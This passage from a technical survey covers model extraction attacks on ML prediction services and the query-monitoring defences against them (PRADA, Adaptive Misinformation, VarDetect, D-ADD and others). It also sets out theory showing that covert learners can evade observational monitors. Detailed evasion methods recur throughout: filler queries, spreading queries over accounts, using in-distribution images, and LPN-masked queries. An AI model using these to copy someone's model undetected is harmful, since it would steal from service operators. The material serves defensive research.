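In one such attack, by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, the attacker sends the model a few real images and trains a rough copy on its answers. The attacker then moves every pixel of each image up or down by a fixed amount, in the direction most likely to change the copy's prediction, sends the altered images to the model, and retrains the copy. The number of images doubles each round. Each handwritten-digit image in the PRADA tests had 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If the attacker moves each pixel by 0.1, the altered image is always √(784 × 0.1²) = 2.8 from the original, whichever way each pixel moves. Many distances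 of exactly 2.8 form a spike that an honest customer would be unlikely to produce.

The detector runs separately for each customer and works as follows:

1. The model classifies the new image, for example as a 7.
2. The monitor measures the distance from the new image to every stored image that the model also classified as a 7. For images it uses Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between pixels.
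3. It adds the smallest of these distances to a single list for the customer. The first image in each class has nothing to be compared with, so the monitor simply stores it.
4. It stores the new image for future comparisons only if its smallest distance is above a cut-off for that class. The cut-off is the mean of the stored images' distances minus one standard deviation, and it never falls. This saves memory by leaving out near-duplicates.
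5. Once the list holds more than 100 distances, the monitor sets aside any that lie over three standard deviations from the mean. It applies the Shapiro-Wilk test for normality to the rest and raises an alarm if the result, W, is below a threshold δ. It repeats the test after every new query.

W lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means that the distances depart from a bell curve:

W = (a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

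Here the x values are the distances in ascending order and x̄ is their mean. The a values are fixed weights based on how far apart the values in a normal sample usually lie.

The following invented example uses ten distances for each customer to keep the arithmetic short.

| Customer | Recorded distances | W |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 6.9, 7.9, 8.6, 9.2, 9.7, 10.3, 10.8, 11.4, 12.1, 13.1 | 0.99 |
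| Attacker | 2.8 (seven times), 8.6, 9.7, 11.4 | 0.65 |

For ten values, the weights multiply the gap between the largest and smallest by 0.5739, the next gap inwards by 0.3291, and the one after that by 0.2141. The attacker's two innermost gaps are zero, so the numerator is (0.5739 × 8.6 + 0.3291 × 6.9 + 0.2141 × 5.8)², or about 71.4. The denominator, the sum of squared differences from the mean, is about 109.8, which gives a ratio of 0.65. With a threshold of 0.96, the monitor would flag the attacker but not the honest customer.

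In the original paper, PRADA uses the Shapiro-Wilk test and has no reference set of honest queries. Juuti and colleagues also tried two other normality tests and chose Shapiro-Wilk because it separated honest from attacking queries most widely. The operator needs honest traffic only to choose δ, by running the detector for a trial period and taking the highest value that produces no false alarms. Zhao and colleagues, in their survey, instead describe PRADA as comparing a customer's queries with a reference set of honest ones using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistic that measures how far apart two sets of samples are.

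Other researchers used query histories to stop attackers from finding adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) flagged a new image if its average distance to the most similar earlier queries was too small. PRADA examines the whole distribution of distances, so it can also react to queries that are unusually far apart.

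### What PRADA caught

Juuti and colleagues tested the detector on two neural networks, one for handwritten digits and one for German traffic signs. They used two existing attacks and two of their own. The line-search attack by Tramèr and colleagues starts with random images and then looks for points near the boundaries between classes. The fixed-step attack is by Papernot and colleagues. One of Juuti and colleagues' own attacks takes larger steps towards randomly chosen classes, and the other randomly shifts an image's colours. The last four columns show how many queries each attacker sent before the detector raised the alarm.

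| Model | δ | False positive rate | Line search | Fixed steps | Random classes | Colour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.96 | 0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | not tested |
| Traffic signs | 0.87 | 0% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 |
| Traffic signs | 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 480 |
| Traffic signs | 0.94 | 0.1%, leaving out one type of honest traffic | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

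The paper claims that PRADA detects 100% of prior attacks with no false positives. This excludes the team's own random-class attack on traffic signs, which PRADA missed at the threshold that gave no false alarms. The steps in that attack were so large that the distances between queries resembled those between real photographs.

Most alarms came soon after the attacker switched from real images to altered ones, but by then the attacker had already learned something. With only 100 real digit images, the team's best method produced a copy that scored about 83% for agreement with the original on test images, compared with 98% after 102,400 queries. For traffic signs, the score was 32% with only the real images and at most 63% after about 110,000 queries. An alarm at query 130 therefore stops the attacker from making an excellent copy of the digit model, but not a fairly good one.

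The line-search attack went undetected for longer because its first 5,000 queries were random images, whose distances follow a bell curve. Juuti and colleagues also included random images in their honest traffic. PRADA would therefore probably miss an attacker who copies a simple model by solving equations from random inputs. If copying a logistic regression takes 41 queries, the attacker would finish before PRADA had enough distances to begin its test.

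To measure false positives, the team simulated 15 honest customers for each model. Each customer sent 6,000 queries, which the team divided into 120 chunks of 50, counting any chunk with at least one alarm as a false positive. If chunks were independent, a rate of 0.6% would mean that about half of honest customers triggered an alarm at some point. The alarms probably cluster in fewer accounts, because each test reuses the customer's earlier distances, but the published rate doesn't show how many. Even if none of the 15 customers triggered an alarm, that would be statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 18% of customers. In the worked example in the background section, half of the alarms would be correct only if there were no more than one false alarm in about 11,000 honest accounts.

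PRADA's main assumption can fail for the type of honest traffic left out of the last row. A self-driving car approaching a road sign photographs it repeatedly, so its queries form groups of very similar images with large distances between groups. Juuti and colleagues simulated this with 207 sequences of 30 photographs. At δ = 0.94, the only setting that caught all four attacks on traffic signs, the sequences caused many false alarms. The team conceded that PRADA may not be reliable in every setting.

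They also considered what an operator should do after an alarm. The simplest response is to block the account. Another is to return the second or third most likely class, so that the attacker trains the copy on wrong answers. Wrong answers would hurt an honest customer more than a block, because the customer might unknowingly act on them.

### Filler queries and extra accounts

An attacker who knows how PRADA works can add filler queries, which contribute nothing to the copy but make the list of distances look normal. Juuti and colleagues calculated how many the attacker would need, assuming the attacker also knows the threshold.

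| Model | Attack | Useful queries | Filler queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Fixed steps | 1,600 | 14,274 |
| Digits | Random classes | 1,600 | 4,764 |
| Digits | Line search | 10,000 | 79,980 |
| Traffic signs | Fixed steps | 6,680 | 41,160 |
| Traffic signs | Random classes | 6,680 | 19,986 |
| Traffic signs | Line search | 10,000 | 99,990 |
| Traffic signs | Colour shifts | 6,680 | 39,972 |

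The attacker needs between three and ten filler queries for each useful one. This is a lower bound, because the team calculated the necessary distances without making images that had them. They tried several ways to make such images, including random noise and real images with noise added, and none fooled the detector. One method submitted only candidates that would pass the test, but after about 50 fillers, finding the next one took thousands of candidates.

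The filler queries add little to the attacker's bill. Amazon charged roughly a hundredth of a cent per query in the tests by Tramèr and colleagues. At that price, hiding the fixed-step attack on the digit model would raise the bill from 16 cents to $1.59. The fillers matter more if the operator also limits the rate of queries. At one query a minute, the same attack would take 11 days instead of 27 hours. *FDINet* (2023) ran a similar test on a later detector, mixing ordinary images into the attack, and found that evasion raised the number of queries by 252% to 581%. Later proofs about disguised queries address whether any monitor can do better.

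An attacker who can easily get real images may not need fillers. PRADA was designed for attackers who have only a few real images and must make the rest. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA is insensitive to Knockoff Nets, an attack that queries the model with large numbers of ordinary images from other datasets. It says PRADA also handles attacks that generate every query from scratch badly, but the evidence on these is mixed. *FlowGuard* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) found that PRADA caught 83% to 84% of the queries from two such attacks, with no false alarms, in a small test on photographs of animals and vehicles.

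Those figures are for an attacker with one account. When Schwarzer and colleagues spread the same 200 queries over 100 accounts, PRADA unsurprisingly caught none of them, since each account sent only two. Juuti and colleagues had acknowledged this weakness from the start. According to *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), PRADA also depends on each account being wholly honest or wholly hostile, and such assumptions don't carry over directly to text queries. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) found that monitors of single accounts missed almost every attack on chatbot traffic that was spread over 50 accounts, and that comparing accounts with one another helped against only some of these attacks.

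An operator could run PRADA on everyone's queries together, but this would mix the attacker's distances with those of thousands of honest customers. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) points out that a shared query log can also leak information about the people in it. If the detector reacts to queries that resemble earlier ones, an attacker could submit a guess and learn from the reaction whether another customer has already sent something similar.

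## Flagging queries unlike the training data, 2019 to 2025

The monitors in the previous section look for odd patterns in a customer's sequence of queries. An attacker with a large collection of ordinary photographs can avoid these patterns by sending the photographs unaltered and in random order. Researchers therefore turned to checking whether a customer's queries resembled the model's training data.

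### Copying a bird classifier with photographs of other things

*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018), published at a leading computer-vision conference in 2019, described the attack that prompted this change. The attacker doesn't know the model's design, its training data or even what its classes mean. They download a large collection of photographs, send a random selection to the model and record the confidence values for each one. They then train a copy to return the same values, starting from a network that already recognises everyday objects.

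The team tested this on four image classifiers, using 60,000 photographs from ImageNet, a public collection of 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories.

| What the model classifies | Classes also in ImageNet | Model's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 42% | 78.8% | 75.4% |
| 200 species of bird | 1% | 76.5% | 68.0% |
| 67 kinds of indoor scene | 15% | 74.9% | 66.5% |
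| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 0% | 58.1% | 47.7% |

The copy of the bird classifier correctly identified most of the birds in the test, although the attacker's photographs included hardly any of the 200 species. When the attacker sends a photograph of a dog, the model still divides its confidence among the 200 species. The resulting scores don't describe the dog, but they show how the model responds to certain colours, outlines and textures.

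The team also copied a commercial service that identifies facial characteristics. The queries cost $30, and the copies were 76% to 82% as accurate as the service. This test was easier in one respect, because the attackers knew what the service did and sent it photographs of faces.

The rules Microsoft recommended in 2019 do little against this attack. Every query is a complete, well-formed image. When the object classifier rounded its confidence values to two decimal places, the copy kept 99% of the accuracy it had with unrounded values. When the classifier returned only a label, the copy kept 76% to 84%.

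Later attacks generate their own images instead of using photographs, but *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) notes that they need millions of queries, while Knockoff Nets needs thousands. Researchers still use Knockoff Nets as a benchmark, for example in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026).

### Giving wrong answers to unfamiliar queries

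Most of the photographs in these tests were unlike the training data of the model under attack. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) proposed giving wrong answers to such out-of-distribution queries. The attacker would train the copied model on those wrong answers, while customers with ordinary queries would still get the right ones.

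The defence uses the model's highest confidence value, y_max, to estimate how similar an image is to the training data. A flower classifier might give a clear photograph of a tulip 0.97 for "tulip", but give a photograph of a kitchen no more than 0.3 for any flower. However, neural networks can also be confident about images unlike any in their training data. To reduce this problem, Kariyappa and Qureshi trained the model to spread its confidence evenly over all the classes when given images from an extra, unrelated set.

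They also trained a second network to give the correct class a low confidence. The customer receives a blend of the two networks' answers:

y′ = (1 − α) f(x) + α f̂(x), where α = 1/(1 + e^(ν(y_max − τ)))

Here f(x) is the true model's answer to the query x, f̂(x) is the misleading answer, and τ is the familiarity threshold. The parameter ν, which the team set to 1,000, controls how sharply the blend changes around the threshold.

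Suppose τ is 0.9. If y_max is 0.95, the exponent is 50, α is practically zero, and the customer gets the true answer. If y_max is 0.85, the exponent is −50 and the customer gets the misleading answer. Almost every customer gets one or the other, because α falls from 99% to 1% while y_max rises by less than 0.01. The two answers mix noticeably only very close to the threshold. When y_max is 0.899, α is 0.73, so if the true model gives "tulip" 0.899 and the misleading one gives it 0.05, the customer sees 0.28.

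The operator chooses between security and accuracy by setting τ. Raising it gives the attacker more wrong answers, but it also gives more of them to honest customers. (The paper's text says that lowering τ has this effect, but its formulas imply the opposite.)

In one test, the attacker sent 50,000 ImageNet photographs to a model that recognised 17 kinds of flower. The defence cut the copy's accuracy to 14.3%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy for honest customers from 98.2% to 91.1%, which gave them nearly five times as many wrong answers. Prediction Poisoning, an earlier defence that alters every answer, left the copy with 63.6% accuracy when honest customers had the same accuracy. The trade-off reported in the paper's abstract is milder, with copies losing up to 40% in accuracy and honest customers losing less than 0.5%.

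Even the milder figure may be optimistic, because the honest queries were held-out images from the same dataset as the training data. A customer's blurred photograph or picture of an unusual variety of tulip could fall below the threshold, and the customer would get a deliberately wrong answer without warning. That might be tolerable in a gardening app but would be hard to justify in a service that examines moles for cancer.

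An attacker who knows about the defence could discard low-confidence answers and train the copy on the rest, which are more likely to be true. Kariyappa and Qureshi suggested adjusting the two networks' confidence values to look alike. They also argued that the attacker would still need far more queries, since the true model would answer only a small share of them.

### Comparing a customer's recent queries with the training data

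A defence that judges each query separately will misjudge honest customers who occasionally send something odd. In *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021) added that an alarm for every odd query could overwhelm the operator's security team. Their monitor, VarDetect, examines each customer's latest 100 queries as a group.

VarDetect first compresses every image into a code of 32 numbers using a variational autoencoder. An autoencoder has one neural network that turns an image into a short code and another that tries to rebuild the image from the code. In the variational kind, the first network produces an average and a spread for each number in the code. Training pushes these towards a bell curve with a chosen centre, so the codes of familiar images gather in a known region.

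Pal and colleagues modified the method by using two centres. The centre is 0 for each of the 32 numbers for the protected model's training images, and 5 for copies of those images mixed with random noise. The noisy copies stand in for an attacker's queries, so the operator doesn't need to collect examples of real attacks. In the team's tests, the codes of attack images were closer to those of the noisy copies than to those of the training images.

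The monitor then uses MMD, the measure of distance between two sets of samples, to compare the codes of the customer's 100 queries with those of the training images. To save time, it draws 20 codes from each set, calculates the distance, repeats this 100 times and takes the average. It raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold δ. Each new query replaces the oldest in the group.

The team tested VarDetect on models for clothing, house numbers and traffic signs, with three types of attacker. The first sent random noise, the second altered a small number of real images, and the third sent unrelated photographs, as in Knockoff Nets. Some honest customers sent images from the classes the model knew. Others sent related images from classes it had never seen, such as other kinds of traffic sign. The results for traffic signs show how much depends on the threshold:

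| δ | Random noise | Altered real images | Unrelated photographs | Honest, new classes | Honest, known classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | alarm | alarm | alarm | alarm | no alarm |
| 0.5 | alarm | alarm | alarm | no alarm | no alarm |
| 1.0 | alarm | alarm | no alarm | no alarm | no alarm |
| 1.5 | alarm | no alarm | no alarm | no alarm | no alarm |

A threshold of 0.5 separated attackers from honest customers on all three models. But at 1.0 the photographs went undetected on both the traffic-sign and house-number models, so the operator has only a narrow range of usable thresholds. The results also show only whether each type of user triggered an alarm, not the false positive rate across a population of customers.

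In a further test, VarDetect blocked attackers with a budget of 100,000 queries as soon as they triggered an alarm. Copies made from unrelated photographs were 81% to 94% accurate without the monitor and 7% to 16% accurate with it. The monitor was much less effective against attackers who altered real images. On the clothing model, their copy's accuracy fell only from 85% to 76%, probably because the copy had already learned a great deal from the real images before the alarm. The main text gives the threshold for this test as 0.25, but the caption of an appendix table gives 0.5. The difference matters because, in the earlier test, a threshold of 0.25 also flagged honest customers with new classes on two of the three models.

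Pal and colleagues then tested two attackers who knew about VarDetect. One mixed attack queries with benign ones. On the clothing model, with a threshold of 0.25, VarDetect caught attackers when 15% of their queries were attack queries but missed them at 5%. On the traffic-sign model, it missed the attacker who used unrelated photographs at 15% and caught that attacker only at 25%.

An attacker who keeps useful queries to 5% of the total has to send 20 queries for each useful one. A Knockoff Nets attack with 60,000 useful queries would therefore need 1.2 million. At the $1 to $2 per thousand that Orekondy and colleagues reported for image services, the bill would rise from about $60–120 to $1,200–2,400, which is still cheap for a valuable model. With a limit of one query a minute, however, the attack would take more than two years instead of six weeks.

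The other informed attacker had a copy of VarDetect's encoder and altered each image step by step to bring its code closer to the centre of the codes for genuine images. The team tried this on handwritten digits with five step sizes and up to 5,000 steps, and the monitor caught the attacker every time. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the attack pulled every image towards a single point, whereas the monitor compares the whole spread of codes. A better attack might try to reproduce that spread.

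### Similar queries and extra accounts

Some attackers make many queries from a few images, so a monitor can look for queries that resemble each other. *SEAT* (Zhang, Chen and Wagner, 2021) does this with a similarity encoder, a network that gives similar images similar codes. Comparing pixels would work poorly, because moving a photograph slightly to one side changes most of its pixels. Zhang, Chen and Wagner trained the encoder adversarially, using some images altered to fool it, to stop attackers from hiding the resemblance with small changes.

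If the operator closes an account after an alarm, the attacker has to open another to continue. A useful measure of a detector's strength is therefore the number of accounts an attack would use up: the total queries divided by the number each account can send before the alarm. *FDINet* (2023) claims that its detector needs just 50 queries to raise an alarm. An attack of 60,000 queries would then take 1,200 accounts, which is a serious obstacle only if accounts are hard to create.

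FDINet measures how far the features (values the model calculates internally from each image) of a customer's queries deviate from those of the training set. It also compares these deviations across accounts, because accounts that deviate in similar ways may belong to the same attacker. Both measures depend on the attacker's images differing from the training data.

### When the attacker has the right pictures

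Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, examined how much protection this difference gives. They repeated the Knockoff Nets attack on five image classifiers and built a filter to detect it. The filter is a network that classifies images by whether they resemble the protected model's training data. They trained it on that data and 90,000 ImageNet images, then tested it on 10,000 other ImageNet images and on legitimate queries from each model's test set.

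| What the model classifies | Attack queries caught | Honest queries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 99% | 1% |
| 43 kinds of traffic sign | 99% | 1% |
| 10 kinds of animal and vehicle | 96% | 4% |
| 200 species of bird | 93% | 7% |
| 256 kinds of object | 63% | 44% |

The filter works well for specialised models, because photographs from a general collection look very different from retina scans or traffic signs. It is nearly useless for the general object classifier, whose training images closely resemble ImageNet. Because the filter keeps no history of queries, the attacker gains nothing by spreading them over many accounts.

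Pal and colleagues objected that an operator can't expect to have the attacker's images to train the filter on. Atli and colleagues had partly tested this by sending the filter 20,000 photographs from OpenImages, a different public collection. The results were almost the same, so the operator may not need to guess exactly which photographs an attacker will use.

The false alarms are a more practical concern, because even at a rate of 1% per query, most customers who send many images will soon have one flagged by mistake. For the bird model, the filter would flag about seven of every 100 images from honest customers.

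Atli and colleagues also found weaknesses in the attack. In the original experiments, both the target models and the attacker's copies were built on networks that already recognised everyday objects. When the team attacked a traffic-sign model trained from scratch, the copy was 54.5% accurate, compared with 91.5% for the model it copied. Returning only labels also made some copies much less accurate. In one set of tests, the bird copy's accuracy fell from 54.8% to 18.0%, but the traffic-sign copy's fell only from 92.4% to 91.6%.

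These detection results all apply to attackers who send photographs from a general collection. An attacker who knows what the model is for can instead gather suitable images, such as bird photographs for a bird classifier, from search engines, public datasets or data vendors. If these images have the same distribution as the honest customers' images, a rule based only on the image will flag both groups at the same rate. A filter that caught 93% of the attack queries would then also refuse 93% of the honest ones.

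Atli and colleagues argued this point without measuring it, but their results for the object classifier show detection getting worse as the two sets of images become more alike. They concluded that a realistic attacker with suitable images could copy a complex model undetected. They considered rate limits, customer authentication and large upfront charges, but expected these to slow the attack while also harming honest customers. They recommended more work on watermarks and fingerprints, which help an owner recognise a stolen copy.

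### Scoring an account class by class

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy* that a genuine customer's image may differ from the training data more than an attacker's does. A model trained on sharp photographs of cats might find a customer's grainy cat less familiar than an attacker's sharp photograph of a fox. In that case, no threshold applied to single queries can accept the customer's image and flag the attacker's.

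Their defence, D-ADD, keeps a window of each account's latest queries, usually 64. It stores the features that the protected model calculates from each image and groups them by the class the model predicted. For each class, it calculates the average and spread of the features and compares them with those of the training images in the same class. The score is

score = Σ (n_c / N) × d_c

where n_c is the number of queries in class c, N is the number in the window, and d_c is the squared Fréchet distance between the customer's features and the training features. This distance treats each set of features as a bell curve in many dimensions:

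d_c = ‖μ_r − μ_a‖² + tr[Σ_r + Σ_a − 2(Σ_r Σ_a)^½]

The μ values are averages, and the Σ values are covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The subscript r marks the training data and a marks the account. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

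The following invented example uses one feature and a window of 64 queries, of which the model labelled 48 as cats and 16 as dogs. Each cell gives the average, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Source of images | Cats | Dogs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 10 (2) | 20 (2) | – |
| Honest customer | 11 (2) | 21 (3) | 1.25 |
| Attacker | 14 (4) | 14 (5) | 26.25 |

The honest customer's distances are 1 for cats and 2 for dogs, so the score is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25. The attacker's distances are 20 and 45, which give 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 45 = 26.25. If the score is above the threshold, the defence returns a random label.

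Comparing queries with the training data within each class protects customers who use only part of the service. A zoo that sends only pictures of big cats has an unusual mix of images, but the images in each class can still match the training data for that class. Mei and colleagues also tried a simpler score that ignored classes, but it performed poorly for honest customers who used only a few of them.

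Each detector was set to accept 95% of honest queries, a false positive rate of 5%. On four of the five models, D-ADD's detector missed none of the attack queries. On the fifth, which recognised 100 kinds of object, the detector missed 11%. A detector that used only the model's highest confidence value, much as Adaptive Misinformation does, missed between 5% and 91%.

Mei and colleagues also tested honest queries from different sources. For a handwritten-digit model, these came from another collection of digits, and in some tests covered only three or seven of the ten digits. At the same setting, the detector missed 8% to 14% of the attack queries on this model, and less than 2% on a model that recognised animals and vehicles. A false positive rate of 5% would still be far too high for automatic bans on a large service where attackers are rare.

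The next table shows the accuracy of copies that Mei and colleagues report for the Knockoff Nets attack.

| What the model classifies | No defence | Adaptive Misinformation | D-ADD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97.2% | 83.5% | 12.1% |
| Clothing | 48.7% | 27.5% | 10.2% |
| 10 kinds of animal and vehicle | 87.1% | 77.2% | 10.3% |
| 100 kinds of object | 49.3% | 51.0% | 5.2% |
| 17 kinds of flower | 82.4% | 27.2% | 5.9% |

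With D-ADD, most copies did little better than guessing, and the protected models lost at most 0.09 percentage points of accuracy on legitimate test images. Adaptive Misinformation did much worse than its own paper suggests, although the comparison doesn't include the loss of accuracy for honest customers.

An attacker can also mix genuine-looking images into the window. Mei and colleagues tested this by giving the attacker some in-distribution images, up to 10% of all the queries for the harder models. Against the model for animals and vehicles, an attacker with 5,000 such images made a copy that was 89% accurate without D-ADD and 26% accurate with it. They counted this as a success for D-ADD because sending only those 5,000 images gave a copy that was 71% accurate.

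That comparison also shows how an attacker can get past D-ADD. Someone who sends only the 5,000 images looks like an honest customer and gets correct answers. For the digit model, 600 images were enough to make a copy with 89% accuracy. The originals were more accurate, at 94% and 99%, but the attacker could improve the copies by finding more images.

Mei and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes honest queries resemble the training data more than an attacker's do. They argue that someone with enough data from the original distribution has no need to steal the model. But Atli and colleagues describe an attacker who has suitable images without labels, and labels are often the expensive part. For example, a company with thousands of retina scans might still have to pay specialists to grade them. It could instead get the grades by sending the scans to a competitor's model, paying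 only for the queries.

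## Whether an attacker can pass for an honest customer, 2018 to 2023

The company with its own retina scans would pass any test that looks only at its queries. Several researchers have asked how general this problem is. If honest customers nearly always pass a monitor's test, can an attacker choose queries that also pass and still build a copy that agrees with the model on, say, 99% of inputs?

Whether an attacker can pass for an honest customer depends partly on how hard the model is to learn from ordinary queries. If a few thousand are enough, the attacker can behave exactly like a customer, and no test of the queries will help. Monitoring queries is more useful when a model is hard to learn from ordinary queries but easy to learn from specially chosen ones, since it might stop people from sending the chosen ones.

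### What an attacker gains by choosing the queries

In active learning, the learner picks which inputs to have labelled, usually because labels are expensive, whereas in passive learning it receives a random set of labelled examples. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, pointed out that an extraction attack is active learning with the prediction service as the labeller. An attacker can therefore use any existing active-learning method that works with made-up inputs, with the same number of queries and the same chance of success as in ordinary active learning.

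Suppose a bank approves everyone whose income is above a secret cut-off, somewhere between $0 and $100,000. An attacker who keeps halving the interval can find the cut-off to within $100 in 10 queries. An attacker who submits random incomes instead needs about 1,000 queries before neighbouring incomes are $100 apart on average.

The same gap appears in models with more features. For a linear classifier with d features and an error of at most ε, an active learner needs roughly d × log₂(1/ε) queries and a passive learner roughly d/ε, leaving out constants and smaller factors. With 64 features and an error of 1%, that is about 425 queries against 6,400. A monitor that forced the attacker to send only ordinary queries would therefore multiply the number of queries needed by about 15, or by about 100 at an error of 0.1%.

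Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested active learning against services that return only a label. Copying a linear classifier of handwritten digits with 64 features took 900 queries, which cost nine cents at Amazon's price. They also attacked kernel support vector machines, which can have curved boundaries between classes. Querying the points where the current copy's predictions were least certain took between 5 and 224 times fewer queries than the earlier method by Tramèr and colleagues. For some models, however, active learning needs as many queries as passive learning, and the team left its effect on neural networks as an open question.

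### Wrong answers that customers can live with

An operator might try to spoil the attacker's training data by giving a few wrong answers at random. Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved that this fails if the service answers every query correctly more than half the time. The attacker sends each query repeatedly and takes the most common answer. If an attack needs q queries without the defence, and the service gives a wrong answer with probability ρ, the attacker needs at most

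8/(1 − 2ρ)² × q × ln(q/δ)

queries, where δ sets the acceptable risk of failure. For the 900-query attack, with 10% wrong answers and δ = 0.01, this comes to about 128,000 queries, or $13.

More efficient methods do much better than this limit. In one test, the team copied the digit classifier with 36,546 queries, for $3.65, even though the service gave wrong answers 40% of the time. Customers would also get wrong answers at that rate.

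The proof assumes that the service makes a fresh random choice each time. It doesn't cover defences that concentrate their errors on particular queries. Chandrasekaran and colleagues examined one such defence, by Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, which answers each query with a slightly different linear classifier. The classifiers all agree far from the boundary between the classes, so the customer gets the right answer there, but close to the boundary the answer is nearly random. Active learners choose queries close to the boundary, so the defence defeated the active-learning methods the team tried.

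It didn't defeat a cruder method that uses random queries. The attacker adds up the inputs the service labelled "yes" and subtracts those it labelled "no". The result points roughly in the direction of the model's weights, because most random inputs are far enough from the boundary for their labels to be informative. A rough copy took up to 10,000 queries, which would cost $1 at Amazon's price. A copy about a hundred times more precise took about 10 million queries, which would cost $1,000.

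Chandrasekaran and colleagues concluded that there may be "no free lunch" for defenders, who might have to sacrifice accuracy to prevent extraction. They still thought errors tailored to the query were the most promising defence. A monitor that penalises carefully chosen queries can push an attacker towards random ones, which are less efficient but show less sign of a strategy.

### Learning in front of an eavesdropper

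A cleverer attacker would keep the advantage of chosen queries while making them look random. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) showed that this is possible for some models if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. Its main example is a biologist who wants to learn how a molecule's structure affects its activity, but has to run her experiments in a lab where anyone can watch. She wants to design them so that onlookers learn nothing useful. A query monitor is in the same position as the onlookers, since it sees every query and every answer.

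A covert learning algorithm has to meet two conditions:

- **Completeness.** With high probability, the learner ends up with a model whose error is close to the lowest possible for the type of model it is looking for.
- **Privacy.** An efficient program called a simulator can produce a fake record of queries and answers that no efficient observer can distinguish from the real one. The simulator gets only random labelled examples. It can't query the model, and it doesn't know what type of model the learner is looking for.

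If the fake record is as good as the real one, an observer of the real one learns nothing beyond what random examples would have revealed. The definition is therefore interesting only for models that are hard to learn from random examples. *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025) describes this restriction as unavoidable in this framework.

The cryptographic assumption is that a problem called Learning Parity with Noise (LPN) is hard. Someone chooses a secret set of positions in a string of bits. You see many random strings, each labelled odd or even according to the number of ones in the secret positions, but some of the labels are wrong. The task is to find the secret positions. You could do this with simultaneous equations if every label were right, but with errors, nobody knows a fast method for long strings. Cryptographers assume that no efficient program can even distinguish the labels from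 coin tosses.

Canetti and Karchmer's learner uses this puzzle to disguise its queries. The simplest case is a model that is itself a parity function. Suppose the model returns 1 if the first and third bits of the input contain an odd number of ones, and the learner needs the answer for 1000. It has already queried two random strings, 0111 and 1101, and received 1 both times. It adds these strings bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, to get a mask of 1010. It then adds the mask to 1000 and sends the result, 0010, to the model, which returns 1. Because parities add in the same way as the strings, the mask contributes 1 + 1 = 0 to that answer, so the answer for 1000 must also be 1.

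A suspicious observer could still use algebra to work out which random strings went into the mask. To prevent this, the learner also flips a few bits of the mask at random, so that identifying the strings means solving LPN. The flipped bits sometimes make the answer wrong, so the learner repeats the process with new masks and takes a majority vote.

Decision trees are harder because the learner can't unmask their answers one at a time. Instead, the algorithm pools many masked answers to find small groups of features whose parity correlates with the tree's output, then builds an approximate model from those groups.

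An operator could also respond to suspicion by falsifying answers, as in Adaptive Misinformation. Canetti and Karchmer designed a second kind of algorithm for learning from an observer who can do this. The learner mixes examples whose correct labels it already knows in with its real queries. The observer can't tell them apart, so it can't reliably falsify the useful answers without also falsifying some that the learner can check. The learner either gets a good model or notices the tampering and stops.

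### The limit on observational defences

Karchmer's *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) applied these results to observational defences, which examine queries and leave the model unchanged. It calls such a defence complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches attackers and stops them from copying the model.

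A defence that is both complete and sound would restrict an attacker to queries no more useful than an honest client's, so it would protect any model that is hard to learn from such queries. Karchmer's main theorem covers an important class of models, those that can be represented by a decision tree whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features. For these models, no efficient observational defence that meets a basic form of completeness can also be sound, unless a strong version of the LPN assumption is false.

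The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an efficient monitor lets honest clients through but raises an alarm when a covert learner attacks. Then the monitor can distinguish masked queries from random ones. Anyone could use it to break LPN, which by assumption is impossible. The monitor must therefore let the covert learner through, and the learner gets its copy of the model. The attacker doesn't need to know how the monitor works, and can choose all the queries in advance.

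Such a monitor can't have a true positive rate noticeably higher than its false positive rate. In the background section's example of a million accounts, a monitor with a 1% false positive rate would still raise about 10,000 false alarms but would catch about one of the 100 attackers instead of 90.

Canetti and Karchmer's theorem assumes that honest inputs are strings of random bits, so it doesn't show that every deployed monitor fails. Karchmer extended the method to features that are independent but not evenly distributed, though only for models that depend on very few features. The features of real inputs are rarely independent. Older loan applicants tend to have longer work histories, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colours. A masked photograph would look like static, so the detectors in the previous section would easily flag it. Nobody has proved a similar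 result for realistic photographs, large neural networks or language models.

The proofs also show how an attack's difficulty grows with the number of features, but not how many queries it would take to copy a particular tree. They cover only evidence in the queries, while an operator can also check who is paying for an account and whether the company exists.

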